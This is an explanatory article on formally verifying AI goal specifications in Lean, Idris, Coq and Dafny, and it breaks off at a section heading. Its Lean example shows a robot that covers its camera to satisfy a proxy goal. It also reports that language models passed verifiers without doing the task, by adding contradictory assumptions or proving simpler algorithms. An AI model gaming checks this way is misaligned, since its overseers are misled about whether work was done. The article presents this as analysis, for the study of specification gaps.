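# Formal Verification of AI Goal Specifications with Proof Assistants

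## What a proof checker checks and what a goal specification is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a stated requirement. A proof covers every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose to run. Engineers have verified compilers and parts of cloud services this way. Some AI safety researchers want to do the same for the goals of an AI system, by writing in a formal language what the system must bring about or must never do, and then proving that the system conforms.

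The usual tool is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs that a machine checks. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly called Coq), Isabelle/HOL, HOL4, Agda and Idris. A single file can hold a program, a formal statement of what the program must do (its *specification*) and a proof that it does so. A *goal specification* is a specification of what an AI system must bring about or respect. A checked proof is about as certain as anything in mathematics, but it only shows that the program meets the specification as written, so people still have to choose the specification well.

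### Propositions as types

Programmers use types to catch mistakes. A function of type `Nat → Bool` takes a natural number and returns true or false, and a compiler rejects any program that passes it text. Lean, Rocq, Agda and Idris extend this idea by treating each statement as a type whose values are its proofs. A statement is true if its type has a value and false if it has none.

Implication is the easiest case. A proof of "if p then q" is a procedure that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, which is to say a function from p to q. So one arrow can serve for both. Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, starts with this example:

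```lean
theorem t1 : p → q → p := fun hp => fun hq => hp
```

Read as logic, the line means that if p holds, then q implies p, and read as a program, it is a function that takes two arguments and returns the first. A proof of "p and q" behaves like a pair, so the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" is a function that swaps the two halves. Lean's `theorem` command is a variant of `def`, the command for ordinary definitions.

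According to Philip Wadler's 2015 article *Propositions as Types*, the logician Haskell Curry noticed in 1934 that one can read the type of any function as a provable proposition. In a manuscript circulated in 1969 and published in 1980, William Howard extended this to "and" and "or" and proposed new types to match "for all" and "there exists". These *dependent types* can mention values, which makes the idea useful for software. An ordinary type can specify that a sorting function returns a list, while a dependent type can also specify that the list is in ascending order and has the same elements as the input. A program of that type must include a proof that its output meets these conditions.

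Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 instead use a logic that keeps statements and types separate. A theorem is a value in a protected data type that only a small core of inference rules can construct. The effect for the user is much the same, since no theorem exists until trusted code has checked every step.

### The kernel and the trusted base

That trusted code is the *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, explains how Lean's kernel works. The kernel takes a series of declarations, each with a name, a type and (for a definition or a theorem) a value. It first confirms that the type is a valid type and contains no loose variables. For a theorem, the value is the proof and the type is the statement the user wrote down. The kernel computes the type of the proof and compares it with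 the statement. If the two are equal after any calculation they contain, the kernel accepts the theorem, and people say that a machine has checked the proof.

The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of where it came from. Users seldom write proofs out in full; they call *tactics*, which are programs that search for a proof, or they ask a language model. A tactic can be long and full of bugs, but its output must be a term in the kernel's language, so a bug may prevent the user from getting a proof but cannot produce a false theorem. Computer scientists call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion. Lean's kernel is also small enough that outsiders have written independent versions, and a cautious user can export a proof and check it with one of them.

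The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean. For a proof about a program, this includes the soundness of Lean's logic (that it proves only true statements), the translation of the user's text into the kernel's language, and the hardware and operating system that run the checker. Anyone who runs the program must also trust Lean's compiler to turn it into C and a C compiler to turn that into machine code. If the program controls a robot, the trusted base also includes the robot's motors and sensors, and the description of the world that the proof relies on.

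The trusted base also includes axioms, which are statements the user asserts without proof. The textbook gives an extreme example in which the user declares as an axiom that `False` has a proof, then proves `1 = 0` on the next line. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and Lean's reference manual advises users to check that only three standard ones appear. In a safety proof, this check can miss assumptions about the world. For example, the command would list the assumption that the brakes always work if the proof used it as an axiom, but not if it were a hypothesis of the theorem or part of a definition.

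Kernels are programs, and they have had bugs. Work on *Lean4Lean* (2024), a checker for Lean written in Lean, exposed one. Lean's developers fixed another on 28 July 2026, according to the release notes of Lean (2026).

### Languages that call an SMT solver

Dafny, F\* and Verus are a different kind of tool. The programmer annotates fairly ordinary code, and an *SMT solver* does most of the proving. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data.

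*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) includes, as one of its examples, a linear search method that looks for a key in an array and returns a number i. Its *postcondition*, the property that must hold when the method finishes, is that if i is non-negative, it is a valid position holding the key, and if i is negative, no position holds the key. The programmer also supplies *loop invariants*, which are facts that stay true on every pass through the loop. Here, they are that i lies between zero and the length of the array, and that no position before i holds the key. If the loop ends without finding the key, i equals the length, so the key is not in the array.

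Dafny turns such annotations into logic by way of *weakest preconditions*. For a piece of code s and a postcondition Q, wp(s, Q) is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees s will finish with Q true. Take the assignment x := x + 1 and the postcondition x > 0. The weakest precondition is x + 1 > 0. If the programmer has declared a precondition P, then, as *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) explains, the formula to establish is

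P ⟹ wp(s, Q)

and Dafny sends it to a solver, typically one called Z3. The solver works on the question in reverse. Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, describe the query for Verus: do any arguments exist that satisfy the precondition and make the postcondition fail? If the answer is "no", the proof is done. If it is "yes", either the code has a bug or the solver needs more hints, and the programmer has to work out which. F\* also calls a solver, but its users write specifications mainly as dependent types, which puts it close to the proof assistants.

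Dafny is good enough for heavy industrial use. Amazon Web Services used it to rewrite and verify its authorisation engine, which handles about a billion calls a second. But Dafny requires a larger trusted base. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, point out that a Dafny proof is only as reliable as Z3, a massive program with a known history of bugs. Nezamabadi and colleagues note that Dafny's own verifier and compiler have also had soundness bugs, so they built replacements for a subset of the language and proved them correct in HOL4.

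In return, users do less work. Zhao and colleagues asked language models to implement and verify 77 textbook algorithms, with matching specifications in three languages. Gemini-3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. These results are for models of early 2026, and the success rates will have dated faster than the ranking of the languages. The boundary between the families is not fixed, either. According to Lean's manual, the project has aimed since it began in 2013 to combine a small trusted kernel with the convenience of SMT-style automation.

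### The forms a goal can take

These tools work on any statement a user can formalise, so it matters what kind of statement a goal is. The table gives the common forms of goal with their types in Lean-like notation, where ℝ is the real numbers and `Prop` is the type of statements.

| Form | Type | Example for a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Preference relation | `Outcome → Outcome → Prop` | A clean kitchen is at least as good as a clean attic |
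| Utility function | `Outcome → ℝ` | Clean kitchen 3, clean attic 1 |
| Reward function | `State → Action → ℝ` | One point for each piece of litter put in the bin |
| Invariant | `State → Prop` | The wet mop is not in an electrical socket |
| Temporal rule | `(Nat → State) → Prop` | Every spill is gone sooner or later |

A preference relation only ranks outcomes. A utility function u assigns them numbers so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Some preferences can't be represented this way, such as those of someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward function gives a number for each step. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the agent usually tries to maximise a total such as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

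An invariant has to hold in every state the system can reach. The standard proof is by induction, showing that the invariant holds at the start and that no action the system can take leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. A temporal rule concerns whole histories, so it can express order and delay ("switch off the power before mopping near a socket"). Proofs about utility and reward tend to be harder, because proving that a robot does the best it can requires comparing what it does with everything it might have done instead.

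### A robot that covers its camera

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an imagined office robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes, and so might just close its eyes. The ten lines below model a version of this robot in Lean. Its goal is to make its camera report no dirt, and it has a cloth.

```lean
structure World where
  dirty   : Bool     -- is there dirt on the floor?
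  covered : Bool     -- is the cloth over the lens?
def camera (w : World) : Bool := !w.covered && w.dirty
def cover  (w : World) : World := { w with covered := true }
def SeesNoDirt  (act : World → World) : Prop := ∀ w, camera (act w) = false
def RoomIsClean (act : World → World) : Prop := ∀ w, (act w).dirty = false
theorem cover_ok  : SeesNoDirt cover := fun _ => rfl
theorem cover_bad : ¬ RoomIsClean cover :=
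  fun h => absurd (h ⟨true, false⟩) (by decide)
```

A room here is represented by two facts, whether the floor is dirty and whether the cloth is over the lens. The camera reports dirt when the floor is dirty and the lens is uncovered. A policy is a function from the room's state before to its state after. The policy `cover` puts the cloth over the lens and leaves the floor unchanged.

`SeesNoDirt`, the goal as the designer first wrote it, requires that the camera report no dirt afterward, whatever the room was like before. The theorem `cover_ok` proves that covering the lens achieves this. Its proof is `rfl`, which means that both sides compute to the same value. With the lens covered, "not covered" is false, and "false and anything" is false. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, even though covering the lens leaves the floor as dirty as it was.

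`RoomIsClean` restates the goal in terms of the floor, and the theorem `cover_bad` proves that the same policy fails to meet it. In Lean, a proof of a negative is a function that derives a contradiction from the denied statement. `cover_bad` therefore assumes that the policy leaves every room clean, applies this assumption to a room with a dirty floor and an uncovered lens, and uses the tactic `decide` to compute that the floor is still dirty.

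The second goal, `RoomIsClean`, requires more than the code suggests. A robot can monitor `SeesNoDirt` by reading its own camera, but it has no sensor for `dirty`, a field that exists only because somebody wrote a *world model*, a formal description of the environment, that includes a floor. Even `cover_ok` assumes some physics, that a cloth blocks a lens, but `SeesNoDirt` itself mentions only the camera's output. Suppose the designer now adds `mop`, a policy meant to clean the floor, and defines it to set `dirty` to false. The proof that `mop` satisfies `RoomIsClean` is again one line, and it would still be accepted if the real mop only spread the dirt around. A single true-or-false value for the whole floor also doesn't settle whether dirt under the rug counts.

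Amodei and colleagues trace this kind of failure to goals that an agent can only partly observe. They grant that there is always a reward function, defined only on actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use in practice. Capping the reward does not help either, because a robot that shuts its eyes can score well without exceeding the cap.

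### Three questions about a specification

People can ask whether a verified AI system meets its specification, whether the specification has the consequences they expect, and whether the specification matches what they want. They can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

A proof can establish whether the system meets the specification, as `cover_ok` does in a small case. It can also establish whether the specification has the expected consequences, once somebody has written them down. `cover_bad` does this by testing the goal on a policy that ought to fail. Zhao and colleagues made similar checks on some of their harder specifications. They proved in Lean that each clause was free of contradiction, and showed that dropping any one would allow unintended behaviour. For instance, if a sorting program didn't have to return a rearrangement of its input,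 any sorted list would meet the specification.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a formal specification requires and what the people who wanted it meant. A theorem cannot state that a specification matches what people want, because only the specification is a formula. People can formalise more of what they want and prove that the specification implies it, but the new formula may also fail to match what they want. Even for ordinary mathematics, Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. To check the meaning, it recommends carefully reading the statement and every definition it refers to.

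Even for small programs, a formal specification can fail to capture the intended task. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by the company Harmonic that 10% of Verina, a set of programming tasks, had specification errors even though the specifications had already been tested. In their own Dafny results, Gemini-3 Flash's score fell from 55.8% to 40.3% after they removed solutions that satisfied the verifier without doing the task. Across the benchmark, models sometimes added a contradictory assumption, from which anything can be proved, and sometimes verified a simpler algorithm than the one the task described.

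With an AI goal there is the further trouble that the agent searches for ways to score well on the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the result as an everyday engineering problem, and one of its examples is a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact condition for a simple setting, in which a robot chooses which rooms to clean and its reward is the sum over those rooms. Say the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. A proxy that merely counts rooms puts the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, 2 against 1, when their true values are 2.5 and 3. In general, a proxy is hackable in this setting exactly when there are two sets of rooms, S₁ and S₂, with

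J_true(S₁) > J_true(S₂) and J_proxy(S₁) < J_proxy(S₂),

where J is the total reward. Someone who had both functions written down could settle this in Lean in an afternoon. But designers mostly use a proxy because they have not managed to write down the true one.

### The LessWrong threads

The idea of building an AI in a programming language designed for proofs entered alignment discussion partly through threads on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI risk. One user started a thread to ask what kinds of language safety a provably safe AI would need to be safe in practice, and gave the example of memory safety, a guarantee that a program cannot write to memory it should not access. Without it, an AI's program might overwrite its own reward function.

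One respondent thought the choice of language could be key to a self-improving AI proving that its new version pursues the same goals as the old one, and to humans proving that the AI will do what they expect. Researchers have also worked on the first problem in HOL4. The respondent had in mind some combination of Coq, Rust and Liquid Haskell, and thought the language also had to be easy to write, or less careful projects would build a self-improving AI first.

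Another participant expected language safety to make almost no difference. With a proof assistant, one can write provably correct code even in C, though the proof must include some extra facts. For example, a programmer who must show that a list is still sorted must, in C, also show that the pointers still point where they should. Mature tools would automate nearly all of that extra work. Most of the work is proving things about the program's own logic, which a safe language does not make any shorter.

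The opening post of *Programming Languages For AI*, a separate thread, sketched a Lisp-like language for AIs that search for proofs about their own behaviour. Users could add new proof tactics to the language once they had proved them valid. A doctoral student in programming languages replied that Coq's existing tactic language could host all this as a library, and added that they had never heard of a special-purpose language whose designers did not yet know what engine it was for.

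The enthusiast and the sceptic disagree less about safety than it appears. The enthusiast wanted a language in which to state and prove things about an AI. The sceptic assumed such a tool and doubted that memory safety would add much to it, which seems right. Both, however, start from goals that somebody has already formalised. Another commenter in the same discussion observed that getting from philosophy to mathematics is difficult, and that a programming language helps only after that. Lean compiles both `SeesNoDirt` and `RoomIsClean`, and doesn't check which one expresses the intended goal.

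## A goal written as a utility or reward function in Lean and Idris

An agent whose goal is a utility function chooses the option with the highest utility, or the highest average utility if it is unsure what will happen. The usual argument for writing goals this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They showed that an agent that merely ranks its options behaves as though it were maximising the average of some utility function, provided the ranking obeys a few rules.

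*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes this theorem in Lean and uses it to define an AI with "aligned" preferences. Earlier, a group that included climate researchers used Idris for goals that span many steps, with a reward at each one. Both projects contain real proofs, but in each, an important definition differs from what its name suggests.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The agent ranks *lotteries*. A lottery gives a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes. In Li's code it is a function from outcomes to real numbers, bundled with a proof that the numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. The agent can also face a mixture of two lotteries: mix(p, r, α) means p with probability α and r with probability 1 − α. Write p ≿ q for "p is at least as good as q", p ≻ q for "p is strictly better than q", and p ~ q for "p and q are equally good". In a common textbook form,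 the axioms are:

- **Order.** For any two lotteries, p ≿ q or q ≿ p. If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- **Continuity.** If p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and some mixture of p and r is strictly worse than q. The weights in both mixtures lie strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Independence.** If p ≻ q, then mix(p, r, α) ≻ mix(q, r, α) for every r and every α above 0. The same holds with ~ in place of ≻.

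Continuity rules out an agent that considers some outcome so bad that it would not accept even the smallest chance of that outcome in return for an improvement elsewhere. Independence is the most disputed axiom. Li mentions the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate independence.

The proof defines each outcome's utility using the agent's preferences between that outcome and gambles on the best and worst outcomes. Suppose a traveller ranks a holiday in Paris above one in Rome, and Rome above one in a remote village. Paris gets utility 1 and the village 0. To determine Rome's utility, the traveller chooses between Rome for certain and a gamble that gives Paris with probability α and the village otherwise. The traveller takes the gamble when α is high and Rome when α is low. The proof takes the greatest lower bound of all the α at which the traveller prefers the gamble,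 and uses continuity to show that the traveller is indifferent at this point. There is only one such point, because independence implies that a higher chance of Paris is always better. The value of α there is Rome's utility, so if the traveller is indifferent at α = 0.7, then u(Rome) = 0.7.

These three numbers now settle every choice between lotteries. Let A be an even chance of Paris or the village, and let B be an 80% chance of Rome and a 20% chance of the village. Their expected utilities are

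EU(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

EU(B) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56

so the traveller must prefer B. Independence is what forces this. The traveller is indifferent between Rome and a 70% chance of Paris, so independence allows one to replace the other inside B. That turns B into a 56% chance of Paris and a 44% chance of the village, which is plainly better than an even chance.

The numbers are unique up to a *positive affine change*, which means multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant. If u and v both represent the ranking, then v(x) = a·u(x) + b with a > 0. Taking a = 4 and b = 1 gives Paris 5, Rome 3.8 and the village 1, and B still has a higher expected utility than A, 3.24 to 3. (Li's text uses this example but gives Rome 3.5, a slip in a part of the paper that Lean doesn't check.) Squaring the original utilities would keep the three holidays in the same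 order, but Rome would drop to 0.49 and B to 0.392, below A's 0.5, so A would rank above B. The proof of uniqueness uses calibration again. Since u and v represent the same ranking, they must place each outcome at the same fraction of the way from worst to best, which fixes a and b.

### An axiom that only an indifferent agent can satisfy

Li's Lean version of continuity is slightly different. It applies whenever p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, so q may tie with p, or even be p. If q is p, the axiom requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than p. But Li proves from independence that p is strictly better than every such mixture. For the traveller, some gamble between Paris and the village would have to be both better and worse than going to Paris for certain.

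The contradiction disappears only if the agent has no strict preferences. The continuity axiom then never applies, and the other axioms hold trivially. So the axioms that Li printed in May 2025 describe only an agent that doesn't care whether it goes to Paris or the village. This agent does have a utility function, which assigns 0 to everything, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also covers agents with strict preferences.

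Li presents the change as a gain in precision. Another textbook form of continuity requires that q tie with some mixture of p and r, with a weight from 0 to 1 inclusive. Li excludes the endpoints to avoid trivial mixtures. But if q is p, only the trivial mixture with weight 1 ties with it. An easy repair is to require p ≻ q ≻ r and treat ties with the best or the worst outcome separately. The uniqueness argument doesn't use continuity, so it can stay as it is.

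Lean accepts the flawed version because Li's axioms are fields of a structure, conditions that a ranking must meet to count as a preference relation. Lean doesn't require proof that any interesting ranking meets them, and `#print axioms` doesn't list them. Constructing an example of such a ranking would have been the best protection. Li reports checking that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the printed theorem covers only independence. Trying to prove continuity for the traveller's utilities would have exposed the problem at once.

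### What Li's definition of alignment requires

Li's structure `AlignedAIPreferences` extends this preference relation with five fields: a human ranking of lotteries, a deference principle, a safety constraint, a utility function for the AI, and a proof that the utility function represents the AI's ranking. With shorter names, the deference principle and the safety constraint are:

```lean
deference : ∀ p q, (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → ai p q
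safety    : ∀ p x, catastrophic x → p x > 0 → ∃ q, ai q p
```

`ai p q` means that the AI ranks p at least as high as q, and `human p q` means the same for people. The condition in brackets in `deference` is that q beats everything that p beats, so people think at least as well of q as of p. The Lean code then requires the AI to rank p at least as high as q, which is the wrong way round. For example, if people consistently prefer Paris to the village, the AI must rank the village at least as high as Paris. Li's explanation of the principle in the appendix has the direction right.

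The safety constraint requires that for any lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the AI ranks at least as high. This excludes nothing, because q can be p itself. Requiring q to be strictly better would help only a little. An AI could assign utility 1 to one harmless outcome, 0.99 to a catastrophe and 0 to another harmless outcome. It would meet the stricter requirement, because it ranks the certainty of the first harmless outcome above any lottery with a chance of catastrophe. But if that option is unavailable, it will choose the catastrophe over the other harmless outcome.

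Because the structure includes the faulty continuity axiom, only an AI indifferent to everything can satisfy it. Such an AI meets the deference principle no matter what people want, and the safety constraint no matter what counts as a catastrophe. Li describes the structure as a source of machine-checked guarantees, but Lean has checked only that the definition is well formed. The paper contains no theorem about the structure and no example of an AI that satisfies it.

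Li's code for reward learning, in which a system infers a reward function from people's choices, has a different problem. It declares as a Lean axiom, without proof, that a learned model has complete and transitive preferences if its data contain no direct contradictions and the model fits them. By default, a model in this code ranks lotteries by expected utility, which makes the axiom unnecessary because ≥ on the real numbers is complete and transitive whatever the data. But Lean lets users override the default. Someone could define a model that ranks lottery a above lottery b and makes no other comparison, and give it a dataset containing only that choice. The axiom then implies that this incomplete ranking is complete, and from that contradiction Lean can prove anything. The function that should extract utilities from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome.

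The structure for safe exploration is more substantive because it requires every action that a policy might take to have a safety score at or above a threshold. Constructing such a policy in Lean requires a proof that every action meets the threshold. However, the user supplies the safety scores, so any policy would pass if the user scored every action as safe.

### Sequential decisions in Idris

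Most agents make a series of choices, each of which affects what they can do later. *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions* (Botta, Jansson and colleagues, 2017) presents an Idris framework for such problems when the number of steps is fixed. The user describes a problem, and the framework supplies a program that solves it and a proof that the solution is optimal. The group wanted to use it to study policies on greenhouse gas emissions.

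The running example is an agent that stands in one of five columns, labelled a to e, and at each step moves left, right or straight ahead. The user specifies the problem with four components. `State t` is the type of states valid at step t, and `Ctrl t x` is the type of *controls*, or actions, available in state x. The transition function `step` takes a state and a control and returns the next state, and `reward` assigns a number to each move. Since the type of controls depends on the state, a program that moves left from column a doesn't compile.

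A *policy* is a function that chooses a control for every state, and a *policy sequence* has one policy for each remaining step. The value of a policy sequence from a given state is the sum of the rewards it collects. A sequence is optimal if no other sequence has a higher value from any state. Botta and colleagues use policies rather than a fixed list of controls because, in an uncertain world, the best control at step five depends on the state the agent has reached by then.

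The agent can also get stuck. Suppose that only column e is valid at step 3. An agent that starts in column a can get no further than column d by then, so it runs out of legal moves after two steps. An agent that starts in b can reach e in time, but only by moving right at every step. A state is *viable* for n steps if some control leads from it to a state viable for n − 1 steps, and every state is viable for zero steps. A state is *reachable* if the agent can get to it from some starting state. At step 4, for example, only d and e are reachable, because the agent must have been in e at step 3.

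A policy's type requires it to take a state, a proof that the state is reachable and a proof that it is viable for the remaining steps. The policy must return a control and a proof that the next state is also viable, so no policy of this type can lead the agent into a dead end. When a control can have several results, the definition requires every possible next state to be viable, however improbable. Botta and colleagues point out that a tiny chance of a dead end can therefore make a reasonable problem count as having no solution, and they leave open how to relax the rule.

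The central theorem is Bellman's principle of optimality, after Richard Bellman, who introduced the method in 1957. With some names changed and the step counts mostly hidden, its type is:

```idris
Bellman : (rest : PolicySeq (t+1) n) → Optimal rest →
          (p : Policy t)             → BestFirst p rest →
          Optimal (p :: rest)
```

This is both a function and a theorem, by the correspondence between propositions and types. It takes a policy sequence for the later steps, a proof that the sequence is optimal, a policy p for the present step, and a proof that no other policy for this step would do better when followed by that sequence. It returns a proof that p followed by the sequence is optimal.

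The proof compares p followed by `rest` with any alternative, p′ followed by rest′. Replacing rest′ with `rest` cannot lower the alternative's value, since `rest` is optimal from any state p′ leads to. Replacing p′ with p cannot lower it either, since p is the best first policy for `rest`. The alternative is therefore no better. The Idris proof has one step for each of these two inequalities, plus one that adds the present reward to both sides.

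*Backward induction* turns this into an algorithm. It starts with the empty sequence, which is optimal because there is nothing to choose. It then adds the best policy for the last step, puts the best policy for the step before in front of that, and continues back to the first step. With finitely many controls, it can find each best policy by trying every control. Induction on the number of steps, using `Bellman` each time, proves that the whole sequence is optimal. The version that Botta and colleagues proved correct is often too slow to use. They also provide a fast version that stores intermediate results but has no machine-checked proof, and they suggest testing it against the slow one on small problems.

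### A two-step problem by hand

*On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction* (Brede and Botta, 2020) uses a toy climate problem small enough to solve on paper. The world is either Good or Bad, and at each step a decision maker chooses Low or High emissions. Low emissions keep a Good world Good, and High emissions keep a Bad world Bad. In the other two cases, the next state may be Good or Bad. The reward for Low emissions is 3 if the next state is Good and 1 if it is Bad, and the reward for High emissions is 2 if the next state is Good and 0 if it is Bad.

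Suppose a decision maker has two decisions to make and wants the worst case to be as good as possible. Backward induction first fills in the "last step" column below. The best choice at that step is Low in both states, worth 3 in the Good state and 1 in the Bad state. Backward induction then adds these values to the rewards of the first step.

| State | Control | Worst case, last step | Worst case, both steps |
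|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Good | High | smaller of 2 and 0 = 0 | smaller of 2 + 3 and 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Bad | Low | smaller of 3 and 1 = 1 | smaller of 3 + 3 and 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Bad | High | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The optimal policy sequence is to choose Low at both steps, whatever the state. It guarantees 6 from a Good world and 2 from a Bad one. The calculation reduces the possibilities at each step to a single number and carries only that number back, so it never lists the possible two-step histories.

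### Two meanings of total reward

To handle uncertainty, the framework lets `step` return a collection of possible next states, such as a list, if the user knows only what could happen, or a probability distribution. (The general term for a suitable kind of collection is *monad*.) The user also supplies a *measure*, a function that reduces a collection of possible rewards to one number, such as the minimum or the expected value. Botta and colleagues required the measure to be monotone, which means that if no possible reward goes down, the measure's result doesn't go down either. This condition let them extend the proof of `Bellman` to uncertain worlds.

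When Brede and Botta gave an introduction to this work at the Université catholique de Louvain in 2019, Marina Martínez Montero asked whether the value in the proofs was the same as the total reward that the decision maker was supposed to maximise. Textbooks define the goal as the expected total reward, which is found by adding up the rewards along each possible history and then taking the expected value of those totals. Brede and Botta use the term *measured total reward* when an arbitrary measure replaces the expected value. The framework instead defined value the way backward induction computes it, applying the measure at every step. The 2017 proof therefore showed that backward induction was optimal by a standard taken from the algorithm itself.

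The two numbers can differ. In the climate problem, suppose the measure is the average of a list and the plan is High emissions followed by Low, starting from a Good world. The three possible histories have total rewards of 2 + 3 = 5 if the world stays Good, 0 + 3 = 3 if it turns Bad and recovers, and 0 + 1 = 1 if it turns Bad and doesn't recover. Their average is 3. Under backward induction, the last step is worth 3 in a Good world and 2, the average of 3 and 1, in a Bad one, so the plan's value is the average of 2 + 3 and 0 + 2, which is 3.5. A decision maker using backward induction would therefore choose this plan over one with a certain total reward of 3.25, even though this plan's measured total reward is 3.

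The cause is that averaging the averages of groups can give a different result from averaging all the numbers together. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. If the same numbers come in two groups, [1] and [2, 3], the group averages are 1 and 2.5, and the average of those is 1.75. Backward induction groups values in this way, by next state.

The plain sum fails as a measure for a different reason. Brede and Botta use it in an example that starts in a Good world and takes three steps, with High, Low and High emissions. The framework's value is 13, but the measured total reward is 21. A reward that comes before a fork counts once in the framework's value, but in the measured total it counts once for every history that includes it.

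Brede and Botta then found three conditions on the measure that together guarantee that the two numbers agree. For lists, where `meas` is the measure, they are:

| Condition | Formula | A measure that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A single certain reward keeps its value | meas [v] = v | The largest reward plus 1 |
| Measuring in groups gives the same result as measuring everything at once | meas [meas A, meas B, …] = meas (A, B, … joined into one list) | The average |
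| Adding v to every possible reward adds v to the measure | meas [v + a, v + b, …] = v + meas [a, b, …] | The sum |

The third condition applies only to lists that aren't empty. Brede and Botta's proof, which Idris checks, is by induction on the length of the policy sequence. With no steps left, there is one history with a total of zero, and the condition on single rewards proves this case. For a longer sequence, the grouping condition allows the histories to be measured separately for each next state, and the addition condition allows the present reward to be taken out of the measure. This leaves the same statement for a shorter sequence. Together with the 2017 theorem, the proof shows that backward induction maximises the measured total reward. If there is no uncertainty, the conditions on the measure hold automatically.

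The minimum and maximum of a list meet all three conditions, so the worst-case answer for the toy climate problem still holds. The expected value of a proper probability distribution also meets them, which covers the standard textbook case. The plain average and plain sum do not, although both are monotone and so were acceptable under the original framework. Brede and Botta proved that the conditions are sufficient but left open whether they are necessary.

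They describe the average as a tempting mistake. When all outcomes are equally likely, a programmer may see no need to write down probabilities, since the length of the list seems to give them. In the toy problem, averaging works for one step but fails for two. If the world tips or recovers on the toss of a fair coin, the three histories have probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and the expected total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.5. In that case the framework's value is the sensible one, and the average over histories is wrong because it gives all three the same weight. With explicit probabilities, both calculations give 3.5. With a bare list, the right answer depends on what the user meant by it, which is a small example of the specification gap.

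The 2017 proof was correct and machine-checked, but for some measures its definition of value was not the total reward people thought they were maximising. Idris could not have detected the mismatch, because it had no second definition to compare with the first until Brede and Botta wrote down the measured total reward.

### Plans in Agda and value iteration in Coq

Some agents have a goal to reach rather than a reward to maximise. An AI planner searches for a sequence of actions with properties that the user specifies. Planning languages are deliberately limited to keep this search fast, so users can't write recursive definitions or statements about other properties. In *Actions you can handle*, Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) proposed embedding the planner's output in Agda, where users can state and prove more general properties of a plan and model how an agent would carry it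 out. Users don't have to trust the planner, because Agda checks their proofs about its plans, just as a proof assistant's kernel checks the proofs that tactics produce.

*CertRL* (2020), a library for Coq (now Rocq), covers a case that the Idris framework leaves out, in which the agent goes on acting for ever and discounts later rewards by the factor γ at each step. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The main tool is the *Bellman operator* T, which turns one estimate v of the value of each state into another:

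(Tv)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

T sets the new value of a state to the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted expected future value, using the old estimate to calculate the future value. *Value iteration* applies T repeatedly. For example, suppose an agent has one state, one action and a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. The true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting from an estimate of 0, value iteration gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, so the error shrinks by a tenth each time, from 10 to 9 to 8.1 to 7.29. In general, T multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most γ, so value iteration converges from any starting point.

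The library includes a machine-checked proof that value iteration converges to the optimum among stationary policies, which follow the same rule at every step. It has a similar proof for policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. A third proof shows that, for a process with a fixed number of steps, applying the Bellman operator once per step gives the optimal value. This corresponds to backward induction in Idris, with expected value as the measure. According to *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022), which summarises the work, a proof rule called contraction coinduction made the formalisation shorter. With this rule, the user can prove that a property holds at the limit by showing that each application of a shrinking operator preserves it.

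These theorems hold for every reward function of the right type. For example, a robot that earns a point whenever its camera detects no dirt has an optimal policy. Value iteration will find that policy, and a Coq proof shows that the algorithm converges. The theorems assume that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities exactly and stores a separate value for each state, so they don't extend to a learned network that only estimates those values.

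## Ethical principles written in Isabelle/HOL

Many moral and legal principles are rules about what people must, may or must not do, rather than utility functions, which score outcomes. Logicians write such rules in *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. Several researchers have built deontic logics inside the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and used them to formalise moral theories. Isabelle can search for a proof that a theory has some consequence. It can also search for a *model*, a small imaginary universe in which all the theory's axioms are true. Finding one shows that the axioms don't contradict each other.

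Alan Gewirth's and Immanuel Kant's moral theories, discussed below, both passed this consistency check. But both formalised versions have consequences that Gewirth and Kant can't have wanted.

### Obligation and permission

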